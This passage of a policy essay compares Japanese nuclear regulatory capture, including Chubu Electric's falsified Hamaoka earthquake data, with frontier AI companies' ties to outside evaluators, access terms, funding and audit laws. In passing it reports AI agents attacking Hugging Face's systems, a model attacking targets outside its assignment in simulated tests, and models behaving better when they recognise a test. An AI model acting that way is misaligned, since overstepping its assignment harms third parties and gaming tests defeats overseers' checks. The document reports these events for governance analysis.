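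Some of his sources had an interest in looser regulation or at least sympathized with the companies. George Apostolakis, a former commissioner of the US NRC, told the review that the NRA was "killing the industry". Even so, the central worry is sound, as TEPCO showed in 2012 when it pointed to the inspections it had passed.

Suzuki's remedy is less convincing. He wants more dialogue between regulator and operator, on the model of Japan's financial regulator. He argues that a company can hardly ask for a more efficient rule in front of a public that distrusts it. This is probably true, but FEPC also preferred to talk in private. Suzuki himself is sharply critical of the NRA's commissioners, who reportedly met its officials behind closed doors to settle a policy on volcanic ash at Kansai Electric's plants before the public meeting. A regulator that negotiates in private needs some other way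 to show the public what it conceded, and Suzuki doesn't propose one.

### Hamaoka

Giving companies more freedom also means trusting them more, and the Hamaoka case shows what can go wrong. Chubu Electric's plant stands in the area where the government expects a great earthquake along the Nankai Trough. The company applied to restart Unit 4 in February 2014 and Unit 3 in June 2015. The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026) reports that the NRA broadly approved the company's estimates of the strongest shaking in September 2023 and of the highest tsunami a year later. The shaking estimate was 1,200 gal, about 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity.

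Engineers can't predict exactly how the ground will shake, so they simulate an earthquake under varied conditions and choose a typical result. Chubu told the NRA that it had generated 20 sets of waves and taken the one closest to the average. According to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), a committee of outside lawyers found that employees had first picked the set they wanted, then picked 19 others that made it look average.

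The trick is hard to see, as an invented example shows. Suppose an engineer runs 100 simulations that average 1,000 gal, but he wants 800. He keeps one run of 800 and adds 19 others that average 800. The wave he wanted is in fact the closest to the average of the 20 he submits. A reviewer who checks those 20 will find nothing wrong unless he asks for the discarded runs or does the simulation himself.

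The lawyers examined 225 suspect assessments and found misconduct in at least 208. Xinhua later reported that there were too few records to judge the other 17. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) adds that the falsification had begun by around 2012, among staff who felt pressure from senior management over restart delays. Senior managers dismissed concerns that employees raised in 2019 and 2021.

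The NRA learned of the problem from a whistleblower in February 2025. It began its own investigation and suspended the review that December, as The Straits Times' *Central Japan nuclear plant operator may have underestimated quake risks* reports. In 2000, by contrast, when a former inspector told the trade ministry that TEPCO was hiding cracks, officials passed his name to the company and took two years to make the matter public.

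In September 2026 Chubu withdrew both applications, and its president and chairman announced their resignations. The company had produced an improvement plan by late November, according to *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026). On 1 December Xinhua, citing Japanese media and their unnamed sources, reported that the NRA's secretariat had rated the violation at the most serious of four levels. A penalty was expected by the end of the year.

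Chubu deceived the NRA, which is different from capturing it. The fraud could even suggest that the NRA was strict, since a company that can get a rule softened has less need to falsify its data. But the fraud began by 2012, before the new standards existed, so Chubu may have been continuing an old habit.

Hamaoka is much better evidence for the other explanation of the failures before 2011, that the regulator couldn't check what companies told it. NISA had not reviewed TEPCO's tsunami calculations, and the NRA did not rerun Chubu's simulations. Ishiwatari, who had cast the dissenting vote seven months earlier, was the commissioner responsible for earthquake reviews when the NRA accepted the estimate, but his independence didn't stop it from relying on data that nobody had tested.

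On 24 November, Tatsumi Kōtarō, a Communist member of the Diet, pressed Yamanaka on this. He said that, according to the lawyers' report, Chubu had feared an independent NRA analysis more than anything else, and that such an analysis would have deterred some of the fraud. Yamanaka replied that the NRA would not carry out such analyses but was considering whether to make companies keep important data traceable, *Akahata* reports.

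Traceable data would expose discarded runs if the company recorded them honestly. Independent analysis also calls for caution, because a regulator that produces its own estimate may become as attached to it as NISA was to its assurances. But the NRA could rerun a sample of simulations without adopting the results as its own. Because it refuses to do even this, the companies keep the advantage in knowledge that they had before 2011.

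### Experts with industry ties

Checking more calculations would take more specialists, and many of Japan's specialists have worked with the industry, including three who have served as NRA commissioners. Tanaka Satoru, one of the professors on the Atomic Energy Commission's task force who had taken industry donations, served from 2014 to 2024. Yamanaka, whose declaration had once left out research money from two fuel companies, became chairman in September 2022. Sugiyama, who had appeared in the 2012 disclosures, joined the commission the same month from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency.

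The commissioners' decisions don't match their past industry funding, although these appointments look bad. Yamanaka and Sugiyama both took part in refusing Tsuruga 2. Yamanaka also presided over the later deadline and the vote on old reactors, where Sugiyama at least said publicly that he felt rushed. Ishiwatari, the only dissenter, and Tanaka, one of the members with past industry funding, both left when their terms ended in September 2024.

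Roles that used to be mixed on expert panels are now separate. The NRA lists utility engineers apart from its outside experts, so readers can tell who is there to explain how a plant works and who to give an independent opinion. This listing wouldn't have kept TEPCO's text out of the 1993 report on blackouts, but it makes a company's contribution easier to recognise.

The civil engineers' tsunami subcommittee, in which the industry was heavily represented before 2011, now checks that members with a possible conflict of interest make up no more than half. The utilities still pay for its work. The limit is better than none, but half the members can still block a proposal, whether the group votes or works by consensus. A count of conflicts would also miss any of FEPC's "cooperative members" who had never taken its money.

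The no-return rule may soon be weaker. On 8 June 2026 the LDP proposed relaxing it, citing an International Atomic Energy Agency recommendation that NRA staff be able to move more easily between jobs. In 2012 the party had wanted the rule to cover everyone. It also said in its proposal that enforcing safety rules must not become a way of stopping reactors. Yamanaka told the upper house that a change would raise concerns about the NRA's independence and needed careful thought. According to press reports, the government has begun to consider amending the law.

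The proposal addresses a real problem, since the NRA needs good engineers and they may avoid an agency that closes off most other jobs in their field. But the ban is meant to protect the NRA from employers in that field, namely METI and the utilities. The NRA could keep the ban and widen its staff's prospects through exchanges with foreign regulators, or with universities that have no industry contracts.

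Experts without industry ties seem to be available in some subjects and scarce in others. Earth scientists can build careers studying earthquakes and faults without a utility's help, and the commissioners who gave the industry the most trouble, Shimazaki and Ishiwatari, came from that field. Reactor engineers need access to plants, fuel and operating data, which the companies control. Even so, in 2024 the government found a new commissioner, Nagasaki Shinya, at a Canadian university. A country that wants reactor specialists with no industry ties would probably have to employ more of them itself and pay for the laboratories and data they now get from the industry.

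## Who funds and employs frontier AI experts

People who study frontier AI depend on the industry much as Japan's reactor engineers did, because the newest models belong to a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies also employ many of the people who understand the models best. How far outside experts can check the companies depends on who pays those experts and what they promise in return for access.

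### How small the community is

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, puts the number of researchers at the top AI companies at roughly 5,000. The figure is based partly on published credits, such as the 1,135 contributors listed in Google's report on its Gemini 1.5 model. Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI publish too little for a similar count, so the total is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Far fewer people may be able to lead such work. David Luan, then head of an Amazon research lab, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the money to develop a frontier model.

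A little over 3 per cent of employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI work full time on safety, according to a count by the business intelligence firm Glass.ai. The columnist Parmy Olson commissioned it for a March 2026 article, published in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and found 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the figures too low, but none supplied its own.

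An informal count from September 2025, which included organisations outside the companies, found about 600 full-time technical AI safety researchers and about 500 people in policy, governance and advocacy. The compiler searched the web for organisations and estimated their staff from their websites. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta employed only about 15 per cent of the technical researchers by this estimate. The share would be about 40 per cent with Glass.ai's figure for company staff. Neither percentage is reliable, because the 2025 count missed many academics, and Glass.ai counted later and used a wider definition of safety.

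The wider AI safety research community is much larger. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences for safety keywords and found more than 2,000 papers in 2025, compared with about 600 in 2022. Many of these dealt with subjects such as hate speech or factual errors, which outsiders can study in a released product. But too few people outside a company can judge whether its newest model is dangerous.

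About 71 per cent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took industry jobs in 2022, up from about 41 per cent in 2011, according to the Computing Research Association's annual survey of computing departments. The survey covers all of AI, not just frontier AI, and companies have hired heavily since 2022. A computer scientist still has many more employers to choose from than a Japanese nuclear engineer did.

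### Salaries and shares

AI companies can pay their researchers partly in shares. A safety researcher who finds a serious problem in a model may therefore reduce the value of his own savings by recommending a delay. This conflict of interest grew in November 2026, when Anthropic listed on the stock market. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* reports the listing and also reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic with a warning about human extinction, pledged to donate his equity.

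Shares are a stronger incentive than the research donations Japanese professors received, because researchers own the shares personally and the shares may be worth more than their salaries. A company could reduce the conflict by paying its safety staff the same amount in cash, but it would still decide whether to promote them.

Many employees speak up despite their financial interest in the companies. *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (Shapira, 2026) reports that more than 1,300 people at frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has himself called for slower development, so his employees probably risked little by signing. Several researchers have made the larger sacrifice of resigning.

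### Grants and free computing

Companies also fund outside research. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's description of its research awards and its joint centres with the University of Southern California and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Anthropic cherche à financer une génération nouvelle et plus complète de benchmarks* reports that in July 2024 Anthropic began a programme to pay outside organisations to develop tests of dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping to build weapons of mass destruction.

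These grants are the closest equivalent to the Japanese utilities' donations, and their effect is similarly ambiguous. A grant may produce a useful test that nobody else would have paid for. But the company chooses which applicants to fund, so it influences which dangers outsiders learn to measure.

Chalkidis and Søgaard call the wider effect "academic research capture". They argue that the industry's money, computing power and hiring have drawn university researchers towards the companies' interests. Among about 18,000 papers from the 2025 conferences, they found only ten on harm to users' thinking or mental health, a subject the companies had also neglected. This doesn't prove that the companies caused researchers to neglect it. Chalkidis and Søgaard also point out that such harm is hard to measure, and admit that their list of causes rests heavily on their own perception.

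Free use of models is a less visible form of support. Companies normally charge for each token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, and a long series of tests can use a great many. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies but uses what it calls "significant free tokens". A company could withdraw the free tokens as easily as a Japanese utility could stop a donation.

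METR probably doesn't depend on them much. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, which would buy a lot of computing. But METR would still need a company's permission to use a model the company hasn't released.

### Access to unreleased models

Access to models used to come with severe limits. METR did its early tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under non-disclosure agreements, and had no right to reveal its findings to anyone outside the companies. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that nobody should call this work an audit, and that METR lacked the access a proper evaluation needs.

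The terms have improved, at least for METR. In October 2026 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had received access like an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* adds that the team has six members, with office space, company computers and roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

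| Tier | Example | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | None named | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third | METR | Roughly an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR can also object publicly to a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. This is a real safeguard, because readers would at least know that something was missing.

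The first tier is more troubling. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after its current review. An evaluator that hopes for better terms has a reason to please the company, just as a Japanese professor who wanted next year's donation had a reason to please the donor.

Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted more control over METR and others too. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that on 5 October the companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, though it would redact confidential information.

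In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research (which tests whether models deceive their developers) and Goodfire (which studies models' internal workings). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

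There is already some evidence that the need for access affects what evaluators write. After OpenAI's agents attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated. Reuters reports that they stood by their findings and said that nothing important to their conclusions had been removed, apart from OpenAI's redactions of nonpublic information. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting and editing. None of the Japanese professors who took industry money admitted anything similar. The admission makes METR and Redwood more trustworthy, but it also shows that they felt pressure to protect evaluators' access.

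### Contracts and silence

Evaluators' contracts can forbid them from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies impose such terms on most firms they work with, but a reader may need the information they call a trade secret to judge how dangerous a model is. *How we protect confidential information* (2026), by the nonprofit METR, describes six levels of secrecy that cover METR's relations with companies and its access to unreleased models. Only a small group within METR may see information at the most restricted level.

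The team inside Anthropic works under similar restrictions. METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. This protects Anthropic but prevents most of the team's colleagues from checking its reasoning before publication.

Companies have also tried to control what their employees say. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had made departing employees promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the terms and released former employees from them. Informal pressure may be harder to remove. Mowshowitz writes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that companies discourage current employees from discussing the risk of human extinction, mainly through "cultural pressure". He offers little evidence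 beyond the fact that most of those who speak about it have already left.

A dispute in October 2026 suggests that talking to evaluators can also be risky. OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages, but other employees might reasonably become more careful about what they tell evaluators.

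Japan's nuclear village relied more on custom than on contracts, and no utility had this kind of hold over a university dissenter like Koide.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR has the clearest published policy on money. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees the most capable models. It refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, and promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it cannot remove. METR's *Featured Research* adds that METR accepts no compensation for assessing risks. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's head, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that one reason it needs so much money from donors is that it has to hire people who might otherwise work at the companies.

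Donors may still have ties to an AI company. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, founded by Eric Schmidt and his wife, and donors advised by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money that comes mostly from the programmer Jaan Tallinn. In May 2021, Anthropic announced its first large funding round, led by Tallinn, with Schmidt among the other investors. A ban on donations from AI companies and their employees doesn't exclude investors.

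The best-known case is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which was for years the largest funder of AI safety research. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, also invested in Anthropic in 2021. Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined the company. According to a summary of its conflict policy, Open Philanthropy forbids staff to trade in companies on a restricted list or to use inside information. These rules can stop employees from profiting from a grant, but they can't remove the donor's own interests.

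These ties are weaker evidence of industry influence than FEPC's payments for radiation scientists' travel, because no internal papers show what the donors wanted in return. Tallinn and Moskovitz were giving money to AI safety before Anthropic existed, and METR has many other supporters. A critic could still ask whether grantmakers fund an evaluator that embarrasses Anthropic as generously as one that embarrasses OpenAI.

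Other evaluators may depend on different sources of income. Faculty, the first firm Anthropic chose to embed, belongs to the consulting company Accenture. Apollo advertises its own product, Watcher. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out rules for evaluators working inside AI companies, borrowing from auditing in other high-stakes industries. An evaluator that sells other services to a company it assesses has a reason to keep that company happy, so the public needs to know who buys those services and who pays for the assessments.

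On paper, Anthropic has a strict standard for evaluators. They should hold no shares in the company they assess and not depend on it financially or operationally. Financial independence is fairly easy to check, but operational independence is harder, since an evaluator who works at Anthropic's desks and on its computers can't continue if the company sends them home.

### Moves between companies, governments and evaluators

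Experts often move between AI companies, outside evaluators and government. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI before he became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. Paul Christiano led research at OpenAI, then founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US government institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Barnes also worked at OpenAI before she led METR.

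People also move from public bodies and evaluators into the companies. Korbak and Balesni led a July 2025 paper on monitoring the written reasoning of AI models, when Korbak was at the UK institute and Balesni was at Apollo. By the autumn of 2026 both had worked for OpenAI and lost their jobs there.

Some of the public bodies also have financial ties to evaluators. The UK institute helps fund METR, and METR advises the European AI Office on how to assess the loss of human control over AI. Although this money doesn't come from industry, these ties mean that a government may turn to METR for a second opinion on methods that METR helped to design.

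Moves from government into the companies raise the same suspicion as *amakudari*. Moves the other way raise a different worry, that former employees may bring their old colleagues' assumptions with them. A list of careers can't show either kind of bias. An investigator would need to compare these people's decisions in office with the advice of colleagues who never worked for the companies.

Some of the moves suggest the opposite. Irving has since put the chance that AI will make humans extinct at around 50 per cent, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse left a communications job at the UK institute to speak more freely. Former METI officials who took jobs in the industry, by contrast, weren't known for attacking it afterwards. But people who leave AI companies and criticise them get much more attention than those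 who leave quietly, so the famous cases may not be typical.

### Where the ties are stronger than in Japan, and where they are weaker

AI companies' greatest advantage is their control of the models. A Japanese seismologist could dig for traces of the Jogan tsunami without TEPCO's permission, and his findings applied directly to Fukushima Daiichi. An outside AI researcher can study released models, but the most worrying model and its training records may still be inside a company. If the company refuses access, the researcher has no comparable independent evidence to examine.

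However, AI experts have more choice of funders than Japanese reactor engineers, who had few alternatives to the utilities' money. Foundations and individual donors pay for a good deal of safety research, and METR's 71 million dollars is over three times what Japan's nuclear industry gave eight leading universities in five years. The sums aren't strictly comparable, but METR can afford to refuse a company's money.

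The AI companies are also rivals, whereas Japan's utilities had regional monopolies and took common positions through FEPC. A researcher who falls out with OpenAI can apply to Anthropic or Google, and an evaluator can compare several companies' practices and tell each of them that a competitor allows more. This advantage may shrink. Reuters reports that the companies, worried about their secrets, have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time, which would tie each team to a single company.

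Public interest in the risks of AI is much wider than interest in nuclear risks was in Japan before 2011, when talk of a nuclear disaster was close to taboo. In one national poll in the autumn of 2026, nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. AI came only 22nd in another pollster's ranking of 39 issues by importance to voters, so this concern may not yet put much pressure on anyone. But it does give dissenting experts an audience and journalists willing to talk to them.

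### The case for close ties

Evaluators argue that keeping their distance would make them useless. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then the company may have used earlier versions internally for months. The attack on Hugging Face came from this earlier stage, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. The danger also depends on how well a company monitors its models, which an outsider can't learn by asking a model questions. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

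The investigation of that attack supports the argument. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. Investigators who accepted the first set would have known less, and might not have realised that anything was missing.

Experience inside a company is also valuable. David Robinson led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit in 2026. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* describes his complaint that the company was not careful enough as it moved quickly "from one launch to the next". He wants AI companies to copy the layers of protection at nuclear plants. An outsider could have recommended this too, but only someone who had worked on the launches could describe what happened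 during them.

Japan's civil engineers defended the utility employees on their tsunami panel in much the same way. NISA, the nuclear regulator, failed to check the panel's method, which shows the danger of a regulator without people who have that expertise. Banning everyone with ties to an AI company from evaluating frontier AI would probably leave the public with independent evaluators who are easily fooled.

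Working closely with a company can also make evaluators less independent. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners have legal authority, and a bank can't remove them. Even so, the official in Kwak's story who assured a bank executive that he was "one of you" worked for a bank regulator. METR's team has less power than a bank examiner and shares an office with the people it assesses, and Anthropic encourages them to treat the team as colleagues.

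## How rules and tests for frontier AI are made

AI companies' ties to the experts who assess them are evidence of motive. Carpenter and Moss's test also requires that policy shifted away from the public interest and that the industry helped cause the shift. Investigators in Japan could look for such a shift in two decades of committee papers. Most rules for frontier AI are a few years old, and most of what the companies wrote to officials is still private. For now, the evidence comes from interviews, public comments, the texts of laws and the conduct of evaluators.

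### What policy experts see

Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* Most of the experts were American, and they included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that developed general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed the experts a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

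| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Deciding which risks and remedies officials discuss, for example by warning that rules would lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Money and computing power for university research |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts, such as what a company trained its model on |
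| Status | 7 | Presenting the engineers who build AI as the only real experts |
| Media capture | 7 | Influencing press coverage |

The counts measure what informed people worried about, which may differ from what worked. Some interviewees might not have thought of a channel if it had not been on the interviewer's list.

Most interviewees did not think the industry had captured American AI policy, though many were uneasy about how much influence it had. Kwak found that bank regulators saw themselves as part of the industry they regulated, but no interviewee suggested this was true of AI regulators. One compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, saying that few credible leaders in AI policy both have no links to the industry and would refuse a job in it after leaving government.

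The interviews also show that the first part of Carpenter and Moss's test is hard to apply to AI. The experts named 14 goals for regulation, including preventing harm, competitiveness and legal certainty. Nearly all of them mentioned preventing harm, but one expert would see a rule that gives up some safety for innovation as a failure, while another would see it as a sensible compromise.

A former congressional staffer described a problem close to the one Suzuki found in Japan, where operators knew more than the regulator and used that advantage. The staffer said AI companies prefer to argue in the "technical weeds", where a legislator is bound to lose. More technical staff in Congress would help, but companies can fund some of those posts too, and the staffer thought technical advisers made the strictest kinds of regulation less likely. That could reflect industry influence or better advice.

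Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reach a harsher verdict in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They sorted industry influence into 27 patterns and found 249 cases in 100 news articles. News stories are a good source of examples, but reporters write about lobbying when it looks improper or succeeds, so the total cannot show how often companies tried and failed.

### The argument from immature science

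AI companies often say that the science of testing models is too young to write into law. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that this claim helps them keep regulation voluntary. In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had already suggested in 2023 that governments work on improving the tests.

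The same companies rely on these tests in their own safety policies. They promise to add specific safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability, such as being able to help someone build a weapon. Yew and Judge describe a cycle in which companies present their tests as rigorous enough to support these promises but too immature for binding rules, and so pay for more research. That research makes the tests look more scientific, which strengthens the case for relying on the promises.

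The two claims are compatible, since a test can be good enough to make a company cautious but too crude for a court to base a penalty on. People with no product to sell also say the science is immature. In June 2026, METR declined to call its own measurements of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol robust.

But an open scientific question doesn't justify doing nothing until it is answered, as TEPCO did in 2008. A government could fund better tests and meanwhile require companies to report serious incidents or let inspectors in, neither of which requires a mature science of measurement.

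Yew and Judge say that they do not consider safety tests useless. Their evidence concerns what companies said and how they stood to gain, so it bears mainly on motive and action. They come closest to showing a shift in policy with the European Union's AI Act. Google asked the EU to make clear that the law did not cover open-source software, and the final text exempts most AI systems released under free and open licences. Even here, it is hard to say how much Google's request mattered, because many programmers and researchers with nothing to sell wanted the same exemption.

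### Public comments

Lobbyists can also influence a regulator by sending it so much technical material that nobody else has the staff to answer it. Legal scholars call this information capture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in the comments that US agencies receive when they propose a rule or ask for information. The researchers collected 40 such proposals and requests related to AI from ten agencies. After removing duplicates and very short submissions, they used a language model to extract the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664 comments.

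The study found little sign of information capture. For the same length of comment, universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as much research as businesses. Organisations of every kind often cited their own work, but 38 organisations made more than half of these citations, and only ten of the 38 were businesses.

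The result is awkward for companies that call for evidence-based policy, but it doesn't rule out regulatory capture. The study measured only what people sent to the agencies, not how the agencies used it. A company with a good argument may also present it to officials in person. Counting footnotes in Japan's published consultations would probably have missed most of what FEPC did.

Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual businesses did, which suggests that companies leave detailed legal argument to their associations.

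### A strict bill and a milder law

The closest AI equivalent to the Japanese committee files is the public record of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans and hire outside auditors every year. According to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, large parts of the technology industry fought the bill, although it covered only a narrow class of models. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, asked for exceptions for open models.

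Legislators softened the bill that August, partly along lines Anthropic had proposed, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. In 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which left out the compulsory audits. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, SB 53's main requirements are that certain developers publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers.

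A strict draft was followed by pressure from the industry and then a weaker rule. The industry certainly acted, and its pressure plausibly caused part of the shift. The first part of the test is harder to meet. Some academics and members of Congress also opposed SB 1047 because they feared it would discourage open research, and Newsom objected that it singled out models by their size and cost. A critic who alleges capture would have to show that the stricter bill was better for the public, given what people knew in 2024. I think a critic could argue this for the audits, which would have cost a large developer little, but would find it harder to argue for the bill as a whole.

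### Who chooses and pays the auditor

California returned to audits in September 2026, when Newsom signed two bills. SB 813 lets the state approve "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, said it put into law a main recommendation of the governor's expert committee, according to La Nación's *Oficial y confirmado*. AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors. Its author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said nobody could expect the industry "to simply grade its own homework".

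However, neither of these laws requires AI companies to have an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. A company that wants one chooses and pays the auditor. If someone sues the company over harm caused by its model, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so the company has a reason to want an audit and a stronger reason to want a favourable one.

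Yew and Judge point out that credit-rating agencies had the same problem before the financial crisis, because the banks whose bonds they rated were also their customers. AB 1405 tries to prevent this by barring auditors from having interests that could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and from assessing their own earlier work. They also can't assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company within the past 12 months. Approved organisations must report funding that bears on their independence. But the audit fee evidently doesn't count as a disqualifying interest, since otherwise no one could sell audits.

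The idea of private regulators came partly from the industry. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license private firms to regulate AI companies. A government would then oversee perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. The proposal acknowledges that the private regulators, which need to sell their services, might help AI companies cheat. *Both eyes open* (2023) adds that regulators and companies recruit from the same small pool of qualified people, who may come to think alike about the risks. It still expects a market with many private regulators to resist capture better than a single public regulator, but its model doesn't test this.

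*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed a voluntary version, in which certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. SB 813 gives companies less, since an audit may help them in court but does not shield them. If the industry had written the law to suit itself, the law would probably protect companies more.

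The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in 2025, also lets developers choose their outside evaluators. Independent experts drafted the code, with comments from companies and many other groups, and developers may sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It asks them to have outside evaluators test their riskiest models, but a developer may go without if it searches and finds none suitable. This exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a company could also cause a shortage by setting terms too demanding for most evaluators.

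The weakest arrangement is the White House accord of September 2026. Leading AI executives went to Washington to endorse a vision that, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, favours self-regulation over government oversight. The accord provides for internal controls and an outside auditor, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so a signatory could appoint a friendly auditor without breaking any law.

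None of this shows capture by itself. Companies in most industries choose and pay their own financial auditors, and many of those audits are honest. But an industry can pay for oversight without choosing the overseer. Nuclear companies in the US pay fees that fund their regulator, the NRC, and a company that dislikes the NRC's findings cannot hire another regulator.

### Findings the companies would not have chosen

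Several evaluators have not given the industry reassuring results, as they presumably would if it had captured them. A modest example is METR's caution about GPT-5.6 Sol, which left OpenAI without a clear figure to quote, although an uncertain measurement does a company little harm.

METR's August 2026 report on the attack on Hugging Face is much better evidence, because it was probably unwelcome to OpenAI. In September the UK AI Security Institute reported on its tests of an early version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web, the model carried out simulated attacks on targets outside its assignment in about 29 per cent of runs, compared with about 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

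In each of these investigations, though, OpenAI controlled something the evaluators needed. It let METR and Redwood Research read its agents' transcripts, and it gave the British institute access to an unreleased model. This counts in OpenAI's favour, because a company set on hiding its problems would have refused. But OpenAI could refuse next time. The UK has no law requiring developers to hand over unreleased models, whereas the Diet commission had a legal right to demand documents.

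Yew and Judge note that the British institute often does not publish its results or reveal whether companies acted on them, citing security and trade secrets. Those are good reasons, but outsiders who see only the published findings can't tell whether the unpublished ones were milder or worse.

The employees who signed open letters risked only their jobs. A company can dismiss them, but it can't withdraw a letter that has already been published, so the letters are in one respect more independent than an evaluator's report. They are less useful as evidence about a particular model, because they give the signatories' opinions without the data behind them.

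### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators can see things they would miss if they tested only the finished model. But the companies choose the evaluators and can end their access, and the evaluators may come to share the companies' assumptions.

I think the more serious risk is that the pledges will shape the law. Several experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that voluntary promises were already setting the agenda for regulation, and one said large companies may want governments simply to make the companies' existing practices compulsory. By the time lawmakers write rules for embedded evaluators, companies will already have arrangements of their own design, in which they redact material and choose whom to admit. If Soeda is right, FEPC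 did something similar by founding the panel whose tsunami method NISA then adopted as a standard.

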